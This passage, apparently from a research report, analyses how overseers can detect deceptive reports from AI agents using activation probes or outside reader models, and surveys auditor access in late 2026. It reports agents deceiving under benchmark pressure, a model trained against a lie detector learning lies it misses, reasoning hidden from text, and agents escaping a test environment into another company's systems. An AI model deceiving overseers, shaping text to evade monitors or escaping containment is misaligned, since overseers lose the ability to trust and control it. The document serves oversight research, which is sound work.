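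How far an overseer can trust a flag depends on how often the agent deceives, as well as on the probe. Under the benchmark's pressures, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived in 25% of runs. At that rate, and with a 2% false-positive rate for whole reports, about 90% of flagged reports would be deceptive. For Claude Opus 5, which had no deceptive runs, every flag would be a false alarm. The benchmark's pressures are meant to provoke deception, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Overseers can't be sure of a new system's rate until they check some of its reports by hand.

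An unflagged report is much harder to interpret. With the figures in the top row, 432 deceptive reports remain among about 97,450 unflagged ones, so the chance that an unflagged report is deceptive falls from 1% to 0.44%. That is a real improvement, but far from enough to certify that the agent is honest, and it depends on the agent telling the same kinds of lie as those in the test. The 56.8% comes from 21 of 37 runs, all by Gemini models, and with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

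Flag rates would also be a poor way to compare companies. In the top row, the probe flags 2.5% of all reports. If a second company's agents never deceived anyone, but their style was less familiar to the reader and the probe falsely flagged 3% of their reports, that company would look worse. Before drawing conclusions from such a comparison, an overseer would need to measure each system's false-positive rate on reports that people had checked.

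An overseer should therefore decide how to use a flag based on how much harm a mistake would do. Holding back a payment until someone has checked the log seems reasonable at these error rates. Punishing a developer, or telling a customer that an agent lied, would require direct evidence. In the Gmail case, that evidence is the record showing that the agent deleted nothing, and a reader's score adds little once someone has found that record.

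### Text from a system that may be misleading on purpose

The calculations so far apply to a generator that is careless or under pressure. An untrusted system may produce misleading text on purpose, which would change the choice between inside and outside monitoring.

An outside reader has a major advantage, as in the training experiments, because the generator can influence it only through the text. A probe on the generator's own activations lacks this protection, and if the developer runs the probe, outsiders also have to trust the results the developer reports.

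An overseer who uses an open-weight model as the outside reader can also keep a copy of the model and its probe, run the same transcripts through them a year later, and get practically the same scores. The overseer can't be sure of this with a closed model as the judge, because its maker can update or withdraw it.

The corresponding weakness is that someone who knows which reader the overseer uses can shape text to pass it. If the reader is an open-weight model, the generator's developer can download it too, and the overseer wouldn't know. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone. A company might test several versions of its model against the overseer's reader and release the one with the fewest flags. That version might be the most honest, or it might be the one whose false claims the reader misses, and the flag rate would be the same in either case. Cundy and Gleave found a serious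 case of this problem, in which a model trained against a lie detector learned to tell the lies the detector missed.

Keeping the probe and its threshold secret would make such shaping harder, but it would prevent other researchers from checking the overseer's work. As a compromise, the overseer could publish the method and its error rates, and release the probe only after the audit. The overseer could also hold back a second reader for occasional checks, preferably one that doesn't share the first reader's mistakes.

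How much protection remains probably depends on what the reader can compare the report with. If it judges only the wording, rewording the report might remove the whole signal. If the replay includes a log that the generator can't edit, a false claim conflicts with the log however it is worded. A probe might miss the conflict, but a stronger model or a person could still find it. Reliable logs are therefore likely to matter more than the choice of reader when the system is untrusted.

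Logs don't help an overseer detect hidden goals and other lies that leave no trace in the transcript. To detect those, the overseer still needs access to the generator's internals or evidence about its training.

### What auditors can get in late 2026

In practice, outsiders' access depends mostly on what companies agree to. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

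The original text gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the published deadlines concerns what they may inspect. An auditor who receives only outputs and tool logs could still use an outside reader from the first day. One who also receives activations could run both kinds of probe on the same transcripts and measure what access to the activations adds.

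The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported that month. Unlike the promises in the accord, these powers don't depend on a company's consent.

Recent investigations show how much the terms of access matter. After AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

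METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had far more access when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

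METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. No outside reader could have established this from the models' public outputs. But the public can't check most of METR's evidence, whereas anyone can replay published transcripts through an open-weight model and dispute the result.

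Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they will have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams and will report incidents. Only a few organisations are likely to get access on those terms. Goyal and colleagues contrast such embedded evaluators with a larger group of auditors who have less access but more independence. Outside readers are mainly useful to these auditors.

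Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of the reasoning takes place without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

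Anthropic has responded by working on monitors that use the model's own activations. It already runs some in production, but Lindsey writes that the tools behind them aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a company with full access to its own models doesn't rely mainly on such monitors, an overseer with only the text has even less reason to rely mainly on an outside reader. Using an outside reader to check an agent's claims against what its tools recorded should be more reliable than most other uses, because a conflict between the two doesn't depend on the model writing down its reasoning.
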